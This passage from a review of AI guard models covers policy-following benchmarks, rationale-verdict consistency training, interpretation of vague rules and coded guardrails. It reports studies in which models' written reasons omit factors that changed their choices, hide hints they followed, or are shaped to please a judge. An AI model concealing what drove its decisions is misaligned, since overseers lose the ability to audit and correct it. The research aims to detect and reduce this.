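ShieldLM's errors look like those of a guard that judges the conversation and ignores the rule. Every conversation in the benchmark contains something problematic by design, so such a guard would flag every rule. Its lists of violated rules would differ from the correct lists by about 66% on the benchmark's measure of disagreement, compared with 64% for ShieldLM.

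### Keyword matches and misapplied exceptions

Zhang and colleagues also examined why GPT-5.5 made mistakes. On separate rules, distractors caused few errors for any model, and most of the mistakes concerned rules directly relevant to the conversation. In 54% of the sampled mistakes of this kind, GPT-5.5 had matched words in the rule to words in the conversation without checking whether the rule applied.

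For example, one rule forbids the chatbot from suggesting that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. The chatbot said that "some might argue it deserves credit" but that most academic guidelines don't allow it. GPT-5.5 marked the rule as broken, even though the chatbot was reporting someone else's view and went on to contradict it.

GPT-5.5 also overlooked qualifiers. One distractor rule forbids giving exact deadlines for deleting biometric data. The chatbot said to "delete it after the event, perhaps", and GPT-5.5 counted this as an exact deadline. Similar oversights explain 58% of the sampled errors on distractors.

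When a policy includes exceptions, they are the main source of errors for most models. The most common problem in GPT-5.5's sample, at 43%, was applying an exception whose requirements the conversation didn't meet. In one case, a user asked how to moderate videos of exorcisms. An exception applied if the user asked only about the balance between religious freedom and child welfare, not for practical criteria. The user asked about that balance in one turn but requested practical criteria in others. GPT-5.5 considered only the one turn and applied the exception.

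GPT-5.5 listed a condition as a separate broken rule more often when the policy used invented terms, with such errors rising from 2% per case with linked rules to 26%. Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. In an example about armed guards at solar farms, GPT-5.5 correctly listed rule 16 but also listed two conditions that make rule 16 stricter. An operator would still have learned that the chatbot broke rule 16. But GPT-5.5 also missed two other violations in that conversation, so its list would have been wrong anyway.

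These mistakes are relevant to whether guards interpret a policy or act on habit. GPT-5.5 clearly uses the text, because nobody could guess which numbered rules apply under a fictional regulation. But it sometimes reacts to a familiar phrase and skips the words that limit that phrase's meaning.

### More reasoning and more checking

A higher reasoning setting helps most on the hardest policies. Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest tested setting to its highest barely changed its matching rate on separate rules, but added 5.5 points on linked rules and 14.5 points with invented terms. Written reasoning added little in earlier tests on familiar harms, and this result suggests that those tests were too easy for it to help.

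Zhang and colleagues also ran two models in agent harnesses, software that lets a model work in several steps, use tools and check its own results. This test used 900 of the 3,000 cases, 300 at each level. The table shows the exact-match scores.

| Model and harness | Separate rules | Linked rules | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 60.5% | 32.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 60.0% | 36.8% | 19.1% |
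| GPT-5.4 in Claude Code | 59.3% | 38.7% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 58.3% | 33.3% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 58.6% | 41.1% | 20.4% |

The gains are largest on linked rules, where a model can benefit from checking each exception separately. With 300 cases per level, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Both harnesses are general coding tools, so a harness built for applying policies might do better. Working through a policy in many steps would usually be too slow for live chat but could suit appeals or a second review.

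### How far to trust the benchmark

Language models wrote all the conversations and policies. Grok 4.1 wrote the conversations, GPT-5.4 the separate rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro the exceptions and conditions, and Claude Opus 4.6 the policies with invented terms. Using several models reduces any one model's influence on the benchmark as a whole. But a different model wrote the policies at each level, so a difference between levels could partly reflect how clearly each model writes.

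Besides using invented terms, policies at the hardest level have on average three more conditions and one more exception than linked policies, and the input is about 50% longer. In the privacy example, the linked policy puts all its exceptions and conditions after the ordinary rules, while the policy with invented terms mixes them in with those rules.

The checklists that Zhang and colleagues used to validate these policies are also hard to reconcile. One item requires every rewritten rule to keep exactly the same logic as the original, and another requires different triggers and logic. GPT-5.5's drop from 35.3% to 12.9% therefore can't be attributed to unfamiliar terms alone. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) isolates a single cause more cleanly because it keeps the task the same and changes only the number of instructions, up to ten.

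The labels are another source of uncertainty. Three models voted on whether the chatbot broke each rule. Human experts reviewed random samples in two rounds, but most cases had no human review. The experts agreed with the models more than 90% of the time, and the team removed the cases on which they disagreed or found the text ambiguous.

Under exact match, a wrong label lowers a guard's score as much as a wrong answer does. If a random 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect guard would match the full list in only 51% of the cases with 33 rules. There is no human score, so nobody knows how well a trained reviewer would do.

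Some labels are also debatable. In the privacy example, rule 20 requires a warning that a boss's claim needs independent legal verification. The chatbot said such claims "need verification" and advised consulting a professional. The official label is that the chatbot broke rule 20, but a reasonable reviewer might accept its warning.

In the policy with invented terms for the same conversation, an exception waives rules 1 and 2. Those rules are conditions on other rules and have little to do with the exception, so the numbering may be a mistake.

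The strict scoring makes strong models look worse than they might be in use. With invented terms, GPT-5.5 gets only 12.9% of the lists exactly right, but 60.2% meet the loosest of the four standards used for the matching rate, which typically allows up to two missing rules and two extra ones. An operator could accept such mistakes if it only needs to block bad conversations, but not if it tells users which rule they broke. Looser scoring hardly helps gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which reaches only 6.0% by the same standard.

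Other benchmarks avoid some of these problems. *PolyGuard* takes its rules from real safety guidelines in eight areas, such as finance and law. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva uses fixed programs to check every constraint, so the scores don't depend on a model's judgement. This works for constraints a program can verify, but a program can't easily decide whether a chatbot's warning was clear enough.

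### Choosing the policy before applying it

A guard can make a long policy manageable by reading only the relevant part. RePolicy, the guard for AI agents that Jiang and colleagues built, has a library of 30 policies with 358 clauses in total. It picks up to five of them by title and short description, and reads only those.

The guard learned this from more than 20,000 records of agent behaviour, each paired with one applicable policy. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for using a valid format, retrieving the right policy and reaching the correct verdict. The researchers shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers and added irrelevant ones, so the guard couldn't learn to choose a policy by its position or identifier.

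During this stage, the share of cases in which RePolicy retrieved the right policy rose from 94.4% to 98.5%, and the number of policies it requested per case rose from about 1.9 to 3.2. Some of the improvement may come from requesting more policies, because the reward depends only on whether the right policy is among those retrieved, with no penalty for extra ones. Still, the guard chose the made-up decoy policies less than 1% of the time.

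Selecting policies seems to improve the final verdict slightly. RePolicy's F1 averaged 88.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 85.8% for a version trained without the selection step. The benchmarks contain so many unsafe cases that a guard would average about 80% by flagging everything. On one of them, OpenAgentSafety, such a guard would score 79%, compared with RePolicy's 62.8%.

Selecting the right policy gets slightly harder as the library of policies grows. When the library grew from 10 policies to 50, the share of cases in which the right policy was selected fell from 99.4% to 97.1%. But the average F1 rose from 86.1% to 87.9%, perhaps because the extra policies contained useful rules.

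SafePyramid suggests a limit to selecting policies by topic. Selection removes clearly irrelevant rules, but GPT-5.5's mistakes mostly involved relevant rules and their exceptions. Selection can also make exceptions easier to miss. If one policy bans sending customer data outside the company and another makes an exception for the company's auditors, a guard that retrieves only the ban will flag a permitted transfer. Jiang and colleagues name only one correct policy for each training case and leave conflicts between policies to future work.

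## Does the written reasoning match the verdict?

When a guard overlooks an exception or misreads a definition, its rationale is the obvious place to look for the mistake. That only works if the rationale is connected to both the policy and the verdict. Suppose a marketplace bans knives with blades longer than 10 cm but allows kitchen knives of any length. The connection can fail in three ways:

- **The rationale misapplies the policy.** A seller lists a chef's knife with a 20 cm blade. The guard writes that the blade is over the limit and flags the listing. The verdict follows from the rationale, but the rationale overlooks the exception.
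- **The verdict does not follow from the rationale.** For the same listing, the guard writes that the exception for kitchen knives applies, then flags the listing anyway.
- **The rationale does not cause the verdict.** A seller lists a hunting knife with a 15 cm blade. The guard correctly writes that the blade is too long and that this isn't a kitchen knife, and flags it. But it would have flagged any hunting knife, even one with an 8 cm blade, because it learned in training to treat them as weapons.

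A reviewer who knows the policy can spot a misapplied rule or a contradiction by reading the rationale. The hunting-knife rationale contains no errors, so reading it more carefully won't reveal a problem.

Errors can also cancel out. If the guard overlooks the exception for the chef's knife, concludes in its written reasoning that the listing is banned, but then answers "allowed", a test that checks only verdicts counts the answer as correct.

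### Scoring the path from policy to verdict

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, studied the first two failures. The team, mainly from Alibaba and Zhejiang University, calls the property it wants policy execution consistency: the rationale applies the policy correctly, and the verdict follows from the rationale. A language model acts as the judge and scores each part:

*S*_pg = *J*_pg(*C*, *X*, *R*)

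*S*_de = *J*_de(*R*, *Y*)

*S*_pec = λ*S*_pg + (1 − λ)*S*_de

Here *C* is the policy, *X* the content, *R* the rationale and *Y* the verdict. *S*_pg measures whether the rationale applies the policy correctly, *S*_de measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale, and λ sets their relative weight. The scale runs from 1 to 10.

In the knife example, the rationale that overlooks the exception might get 3 for applying the policy and 10 for leading to the verdict. The contradictory answer might get 10 and 2. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 6.5 and 6, which are close even though the faults are very different. The hunting-knife answer gets the maximum of 10.

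Wang and colleagues divide contradictions between rationale and verdict into under-enforcement, where the rationale identifies harm but the verdict allows the content, and over-enforcement, where the rationale clears the content but the verdict blocks it. They plot how often each occurs but give no percentages in the text. Both remained after ordinary fine-tuning, and each of the two stages of their own training made both less common.

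In the first stage, DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, receives the policy, the content and the correct verdict, and writes a rationale. The researchers train the guard on the rationales with high consistency scores. These rationales justify a verdict that DeepSeek-R1 was given, so they may differ from the reasoning needed to reach one.

The second stage works on the guard's internal activity. Attention heads are components of a language model that move information between positions in the text. The researchers used causal tracing, which changes the activity of individual components and measures the effect, to find the heads most involved in writing the rationale and those most involved in giving the verdict. They added up the average activity of each group to get two vectors, *v*_R for the rationale and *v*_Y for the verdict. Training then penalises differences from the vectors *v*\*_R and *v*\*_Y,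 which come from highly consistent examples:

*L* = ‖*v*_R − *v*\*_R‖² + ‖*v*_Y − *v*\*_Y‖² + η‖(*v*_Y − *v*_R) − (*v*\*_Y − *v*\*_R)‖²

The last term penalizes changes in the gap between the two vectors. Suppose each vector is a single number and the targets are 2 and 5. If the guard's values are 3 and 6, both are off by 1 but the gap is still 3, so the penalty is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the values are 3 and 4, both are again off by 1, but the gap has shrunk from 3 to 1, so the penalty is 2 + 4η.

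Aligning randomly chosen heads helped less, so the choice of heads seems to matter. But the method only makes the guard's activity resemble that seen in consistent examples, which does not show that the verdict depends on the rationale.

### What the consistency scores mean

The results for the 7-billion-parameter guard on user prompts show that consistency and accuracy can come apart:

| Version | Average F1 | Consistency score |
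|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94% | 8.02 |
| Without training on selected rationales | 75.90% | 9.13 |
| Without alignment of internal activity | 81.10% | 9.11 |
| Full training | 81.58% | 9.39 |

A guard's verdict can evidently match its written reasoning and still be wrong. The two partial versions are almost equally consistent, but one has an F1 five points higher. In a separate comparison, a guard trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, scored higher for consistency than the full method (9.65 against 9.36), but its F1 was 0.9 points lower.

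Small differences in the consistency score are also hard to interpret. The same base model scores 8.02 in one of the paper's tables and 8.39 in another, although its F1 is the same in both. That 0.37-point gap is larger than the 0.28-point gain from aligning the internal activity.

Another problem is that Wang and colleagues select the training rationales by the same kind of judge score that they later report, so the guard may have learned to write rationales that score well with the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that more human checking would help. Part of the judge's prompt also concerns harm in general and instructs it to deduct two points for each type of harm that the rationale misses, so the judge may not be much use for checking a rule about blade lengths.

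The gain in accuracy over earlier guards is small. ConsisGuard's average F1 on prompts was 81.58%, compared with 80.82% for GuardReasoner-8B, and its lead on chatbot answers was 0.43 points. All of these tests use one set of 25 risk categories. They provide some evidence that training can reduce contradictions, but no evidence that the guard would apply a different policy.

### When people check the reasoning

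*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports a human review of Arbiter, the guard that generates arguments for both a safe and an unsafe reading before it decides. Two annotators read its reasoning on 200 prompts, half of them unsafe. Arbiter's verdict matched the conclusion of its reasoning in about 85% of cases, and that conclusion was correct in about 80%.

On the full test set, Arbiter's verdicts were right about 86% of the time, which makes them more accurate than the reasoning that supposedly produced them. If the mismatches were random slips, the verdict would be right only when both steps succeeded or both failed:

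0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, or 71%.

The verdict therefore seems to depend on information missing from the written conclusion. However, Arbiter has only 40 tokens to compare its two hypotheses, so some mismatches may occur simply because it runs out of space before reaching a conclusion.

A mismatch counts as a fault in these figures, but an operator might sometimes prefer one. If a guard reasons badly and still gives the right verdict, forcing it to follow its reasoning would make it less accurate, though its mistakes would be easier to trace.

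### Did the reasoning produce the verdict?

*RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard save time by giving their verdicts before explaining them, so the explanations cannot contribute to the decision. ThinkGuard-8B takes about 38 milliseconds to give a verdict and another 1,450 to explain it.

Like LPG, RealGuard reasons in latent tokens that an operator can't read. A separate 1-billion-parameter model turns them into an explanation on request, and a model judge rated up to 87.73% of these explanations acceptable. But the separate model also receives the conversation, so it could write many acceptable explanations from that alone. The latent tokens improved the explanations somewhat, which is evidence that the tokens carry useful information. But as with LR-Guard, a convincing explanation may not match the decision.

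Guards that reason before giving a verdict are harder to judge. When the guard in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* rewrote its rationales, only 5.08% of its verdicts changed. The paper also uses a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the verdict from the model's internal state. The probe was fitted to the state at the moment of the verdict and then applied to earlier states. Its average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

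The probe adds to the evidence that the verdict was usually fixed early, but a flat average confidence could hide rises in some cases and falls in others. The guard also judged familiar harms without a supplied policy, so it had no unusual definitions to look up. According to the paper, reasoning should help more with rules that require several steps, as it did for GPT-5.5 on SafePyramid's hardest policies.

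A more direct test would change the rationale itself. In the knife example, a tester could replace "15 cm, over the limit" with "8 cm, within the limit" and have the guard continue from there. If the verdict stays the same, the guard is probably not using that statement. If the verdict changes, the statement can influence it, although something else might have determined the original verdict.

Arbiter's developers ran a related test. Besides its reasoning, Arbiter lists the words that made a prompt unsafe. When they deleted all the listed words, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. So the guard relies on those words. But deleting "build a bomb" from a prompt also removes the harmful request, and almost any working guard would respond to that. Deleting an equal number of other words would have been a useful comparison.

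### Influences that the explanation leaves out

A rationale can contribute to a verdict and still omit a factor that changed the outcome. For example, a forum's software might include in the guard's input whether a post comes from a verified account. If verification makes the guard more likely to allow a post, its rationales could still refer only to the policy and leave out the account's status.

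In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this kind of influence. The models chose the better of two answers and gave a reason. The researchers added irrelevant labels, such as whether an answer dated from 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts.

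The table shows how many percentage points the date labels shifted the judges' choices and how often the judges mentioned the dates in their reasons.

| Judge | Factual: shift | Factual: mentioned | Creative: shift | Creative: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

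The largest shift was 71 points, for Claude 3 Haiku on creative texts, and its written reasons never mentioned the dates. The reasons from Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates for factual answers, but the dates still influenced both models. An auditor who read only the reasons would have missed most of the effect.

These judges are older models, and their output format put the choice before the reason. The study therefore shows how incomplete an explanation written after a verdict can be. A model that reasons before giving its verdict could at least mention what influences it.

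Newer reasoning models mention such influences more often, but not reliably. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an indication of which answer the user prefers. Over 41,832 runs, when a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

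*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed more than half of the acknowledgements of the hints. In 11.8% of cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither its thinking nor its answer. This suggests that, for a guard like gpt-oss-safeguard, the chain of thought is a better record of its reasoning than the short rationale in the JSON answer.

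The two results are hard to reconcile. If only 11.8% of cases went unmentioned, the acknowledgement rate was near the top of the first paper's range, so the papers probably use different standards for what counts as acknowledgement. Neither paper tested guards, and answering exam questions is quite different from applying a policy. But the results do show that completeness varies too much between models for an operator to assume that a chain of thought is complete.

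Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to reduce this problem in models that judge summaries. They gave the judges the same texts with correct, false or meaningless labels, and found that the labels affected both the rankings and the explanations. They also compared explanations when the ranking stayed the same, which can reveal a judge that finds new arguments for the same decision.

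In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each summary, with supporting passages from the source. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores the summaries using only those notes. Finally, it adds up the scores to rank the summaries. This made the judges considerably less sensitive to the labels.

A guard could similarly split its work into two calls. The first would record the relevant facts, such as "hunting knife, blade 15 cm", and the second would receive only those facts and the policy. A verified badge or an alarming photograph then couldn't affect the second call directly. A biased first call could still leave out a fact that matters, and the operator would pay for two calls instead of one.

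### Why OpenAI left the reasoning alone

OpenAI took almost the opposite approach to ConsisGuard and put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning. One reason it gave was that operators need to understand how the models reason about a policy to use them well. The other was that it had joined other laboratories in a position paper asking developers to consider how their choices affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning.

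A guard model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write such reasoning without changing how it reaches its verdicts. Suppose a guard flags all hunting knives, whatever the policy says. If its reasoning isn't trained, it might write "this looks like a weapon", which would alert the operator to the problem. If training penalises any rationale that doesn't cite the policy, the guard might write about blade length instead and still flag every hunting knife.

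OpenAI warns in its report that the written reasoning may contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. For instance, a guard might cite a ban on selling to minors that appears nowhere in the marketplace's rules. OpenAI has not published how often this happens. The hallucination tests in the same report ask for facts about the world and about people, so they are little help in estimating how often a guard invents rules.

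If a guard's written reasoning cites a rule that isn't in the operator's policy, the guard may have applied a rule from its training instead of the policy. The invented rule is then valuable evidence of how the guard reached its verdict. It may also be a stray mistake that had no effect on the verdict. An operator can tell which by adding a line to the policy that explicitly permits what the invented rule forbids, then checking whether the verdict changes.

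A guard trained on written explanations may still write explanations that don't reflect how it reached its verdict. AdaGuard learns from written analyses, but Feng and colleagues state that neither those analyses nor the ones the guard writes are a verified account of its internal computation. They also did not check whether the explanations were factually correct.

### Using a rationale to improve a policy

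A rationale can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the guard reached its verdict. Majumdar and colleagues had models support their verdicts on Bluesky posts with excerpts from the policy, then compared the excerpts. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 gave the same verdict, they tended to cite the same rules. The rank correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82 for those posts and 0.58 for posts on which they disagreed.

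When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude" and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. A policy writer could use this pattern to find the sentence that needs work. It would be useful even if both models reached their verdicts before selecting a rule to cite, because the policy could evidently support either verdict.

The same data are weaker evidence about which rules the models read. Gemma never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and neither model cited 40.1%. Some of those rules may have had no relevant posts in the sample, and others may have influenced a verdict without appearing in the explanation. To find out whether an uncited rule affects verdicts, an operator has to delete or change it and run the posts again.

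Rationales can also help an operator sort mistakes by the repair they need. Suppose the marketplace collects 60 wrong verdicts and finds the following:

| What the rationale shows | Cases | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| It overlooks the exception for kitchen knives | 35 | Put the exception in the same sentence as the ban |
| It gets a fact wrong, such as reading 8 inches as 8 cm | 15 | Require sellers to give lengths in centimetres |
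| It reaches the right conclusion but the verdict contradicts it | 10 | Have software detect the contradiction and send the listing to a person |

The operator can use the table to decide what to try, but can tell whether it worked only by checking new verdicts. The rationales might start to mention the kitchen-knife exception while the guard continues to flag chef's knives, much as happened with reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose*. The operator should also read some rationales for correct verdicts, since a guard that is right for the wrong reason may get the next listing wrong.

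If the guard has to quote the rule it applies, a simple program can check whether the quotation appears in the policy. This catches invented rules but not misread ones, and the guard can still quote a rule that played no part in its decision.

That last possibility matters most when an operator passes the explanation on to users. A seller who learns that a hunting knife was rejected for its 15 cm blade may relist it with an 8 cm blade, and the guard may flag it again. The operator can test for this problem in advance by shortening the blade in the listing and, separately, raising the limit in the policy to 20 cm. Either change should make the knife acceptable. If the guard still flags it, the blade length cited in the explanation did not decide the verdict.

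## Vague rules, and the choice between interpretation and formal code

A limit on blade length gives a guard model a number to check. Many safety rules instead use words like "harassment" or "credible", and two careful readers can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether such a rule applies. Someone then has to interpret the rule, which means choosing between readings that the text allows.

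### Vehicles in the park

The standard example of a vague rule comes from legal philosophy. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is in the clear core of the word "vehicle", but a bicycle, roller skates and a toy car are in its doubtful margin, where the ordinary meaning of the word doesn't settle whether the rule applies.

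Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that a rule's purpose matters even in core cases. Suppose some citizens want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but a reader who thinks the rule is meant to keep the park quiet and safe may doubt that it applies to the memorial.

Neither view expects a park keeper to stop a baby stroller under a ban on vehicles, but their reasons differ. A post on the law blog Balkinization (2008) argues that people never call a stroller a vehicle, so ordinary meaning settles the case. A review in the online journal Jotwell argues that the word does cover strollers, and that the rule's purpose solves the problem "without anyone noticing". Because the verdict is the same either way, it doesn't reveal which method the reader used, and the same is true of a guard model's verdict.

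### One post, two verdicts

Suppose a forum bans posts that "contain credible threats of violence" so that members can take part without fear. This rule clearly covers "I'll be outside your flat at eight with a knife" but not "I'm going to murder you at chess tomorrow".

One member then writes to another, who runs a shop: "You lock up alone on Thursdays. Such a quiet street." Under a literal reading of the rule, the forum should allow the post because it contains no threat, but the rule's purpose is to stop exactly this kind of message.

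A rule's purpose can also favour the author of a post. If the shopkeeper copies a threat she has received into a post and asks how to report it, her post contains a credible threat, but removing the post would harm the person the rule is meant to protect.

The word "credible" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the author is able and likely to act, or that a reasonable reader would believe the threat. A frightening message from an anonymous author on another continent might be credible only in the second sense. A guard that receives only the post can't check whether the author is able to act, so it may apply the second meaning even if the operator intended the first.

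The operator can rewrite the rule to settle these cases, but other posts will raise doubts that the new wording doesn't cover.

### How models weigh letter and purpose

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested how models apply everyday rules, including one against vehicles in a park. In another, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance by unruly pets. For each rule, they wrote four kinds of case:

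| Who enters the restaurant | Breaks the letter? | Goes against the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly dog | yes | yes |
| A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | yes | no |
| A man with a naughty pet monkey | no | yes |
| Colleagues meeting for dinner | no | no |

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models from 2024 rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in each case broke the rule. Some of the cases came from an earlier study, and the researchers wrote matching new ones that could not have been in the models' training data.

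A rule's letter and its purpose both affected the ratings given by the people and by every model. On the new cases, breaking the letter raised the models' ratings by 2.6 to 3.5 points and going against the purpose raised them by 2.4 to 3.2, so the models gave the two almost equal weight. Newer models also showed both effects, even when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the scale.

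This is good evidence that models can apply a rule to new facts, but weaker evidence that they read the rule, because each rule stayed the same. Changing the rule's stated purpose would be a better test. For example, if the restaurant banned dogs because of customers' allergies, the guide dog would violate the rule's purpose as well as its wording.

Factors unrelated to a rule can also change how models weigh its letter against its purpose. In another experiment, the researchers told models either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. The models produced a single token in both conditions, so the instruction to reflect gave them no extra time to think. When a case broke the letter of the rule but not its purpose, Gemini Pro 1.5 called it a violation 70% of the time when told to reflect and 54% under time pressure. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no significant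 change, but the instructions affected all four models in a newer group to some degree.

Longer reasoning made no detectable difference for most models. One exception was gpt-oss-120b, the base model for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, which found more violations at low reasoning effort than at medium or high. The study did not test the guard itself, but operators who change its effort setting should recheck borderline cases.

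### How often models disagree about one rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement by having five open-weight models judge whether chatbot answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each of 56 rules. The paper adapted these rules from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023.

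For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85%. One of these two requires an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". An ordinary answer about a spreadsheet formula indicates no such desire, so it breaks the rule as written but does not go against the rule's purpose.

The measure is strict, because a single dissenting model counts as disagreement. If each model independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, the five would disagree in about half of all conversations. The 85% figure is much more serious, because it is close to the 94% disagreement rate of five coin tosses.

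The study by He and colleagues can't show whether human reviewers would agree more often, because it didn't have people judge the same conversations. Other evidence suggests they might not. In the study by Nunes and colleagues, people's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the first four models. However, the human ratings came from different people, while each model's came from repeated runs of that model, which naturally vary less. In Berlin and Swanda's comparison at Cisco, which is closer to content moderation, three human annotators also disagreed more often than three models.

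### Fixing the method or rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to tell every model which method of interpretation to use. They wrote twelve instructions, including one to read the rule narrowly by its words and one to read it broadly by its purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they received no method. Most methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

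The experiment also showed how the models interpret rules by default. The researchers took the cases in which the narrow and broad instructions led to opposite verdicts and checked which verdict each model gave with neither instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, but most leaned towards the narrow one on a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. If an operator doesn't specify how to interpret the rules, a model may therefore read some broadly and others narrowly.

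The second remedy was to have a model rewrite the rule until different methods led to the same verdict. One model judged each conversation under all twelve methods. Disagreement was measured as the entropy of the twelve verdicts, which is 0 when they all agree, 0.41 when they split eleven to one, and 1 when they split evenly.

| Original rule: the answer must… | Revised rule: the answer must… | Entropy before | Entropy after |
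|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

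The first revision turns a duty into a ban, though most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly complies with the new one. Disagreement probably fell because almost every ordinary conversation now complies.

Entropy would also be zero for a rule that every answer breaks, so a low score doesn't mean the rule is good. He and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent. Because all twelve verdicts came from one model, the results don't show that different models would agree on how to apply the revised rules.

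### Does a guard interpret?

The argument that guard models interpret a policy is that they can apply its general words to facts nobody listed in advance. They can also cite a clause to support a verdict, which gives people something specific to dispute.

Guard models may have learned both abilities by imitating the many human arguments about rules in their training data. That wouldn't rule out interpretation, since people also learn to apply rules from examples, as long as the verdict depends on the policy's text. A cited clause doesn't prove that dependence, because it may not have produced the verdict.

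A counterargument is that a guard need not follow its own earlier decisions. In common-law countries, courts follow precedent, so a ruling on roller skates limits what the next court can decide about skateboards. A guard that allows the message about the quiet street on Monday may still block a similar one on Tuesday.

Operators can partly make up for this by turning off random sampling, so that the same input normally gets the same verdict, and by putting past rulings in the policy or retrieving them for each case, as CaseLaw does. But posts rarely repeat word for word, so the guard still has to decide which past case is most like the new one, which also requires interpretation.

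The more serious objection is that when the policy doesn't settle a case, a guard may decide it by its safety prior or default method without mentioning either in its rationale. Nunes and colleagues read a small sample of models' reasoning traces and found that the models tended to argue from the rule's words, even in cases that violated only its purpose. Few traces mentioned purpose, although it clearly affected the models' verdicts.

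Human readers do this too, as the stroller shows, but they differ mainly in the institutions around them. Legal systems limit the effects of ambiguity, for example through appeals, though He and colleagues point out that they don't eliminate it. American courts can also strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour. A guard that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" can't report that the rule doesn't settle the case.

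An operator could add a third label for unclear cases and send those posts to a person. The guard may not apply that label everywhere the rule is unclear, so a more direct check is to run it twice, instructing it to read the rule narrowly the first time and broadly the second. If the verdicts differ, the rule is probably unclear about that post. This check doubles the compute and misses unclear cases that get the same verdict both times.

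This evidence suggests that guards can do much of what an interpreter does with a single case. Unlike judges, however, they are not required to follow precedent or explain departures from it, so their choices are harder to check.

### Rules as code

An operator can also remove the guard's discretion by turning a rule into a check written in code. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call such checks symbolic guardrails. For example, an airline's AI agent must not cancel a flight that the customer has already taken. A short program can look up the flight before each cancellation and reject the request if the plane has left.

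Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined the policies for three AI agents: an airline assistant, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the policies' 126 requirements, or 74%, and 88 of those needed only simple methods, such as checking a value or showing a confirmation button.

These policies were unusually precise. When the team reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security, 61% of them stated no requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Language models, not hospital staff, wrote most of the medical policy. Code could probably enforce a much smaller share of a forum's rules on harassment.

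Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with the full policy in their prompts, with and without the code.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no code | Tasks completed, no code | Tasks completed, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

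With the code in place, violations fell to zero, but only because the same checks defined a violation and blocked it. The agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without it, which is a more informative result. When the code rejected an action, it returned an error message with the reason, which probably helped the agent find a permitted alternative. The gains on the airline test are small and could be due to chance, since it had only 50 tasks.

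### A model checker against a typed guard

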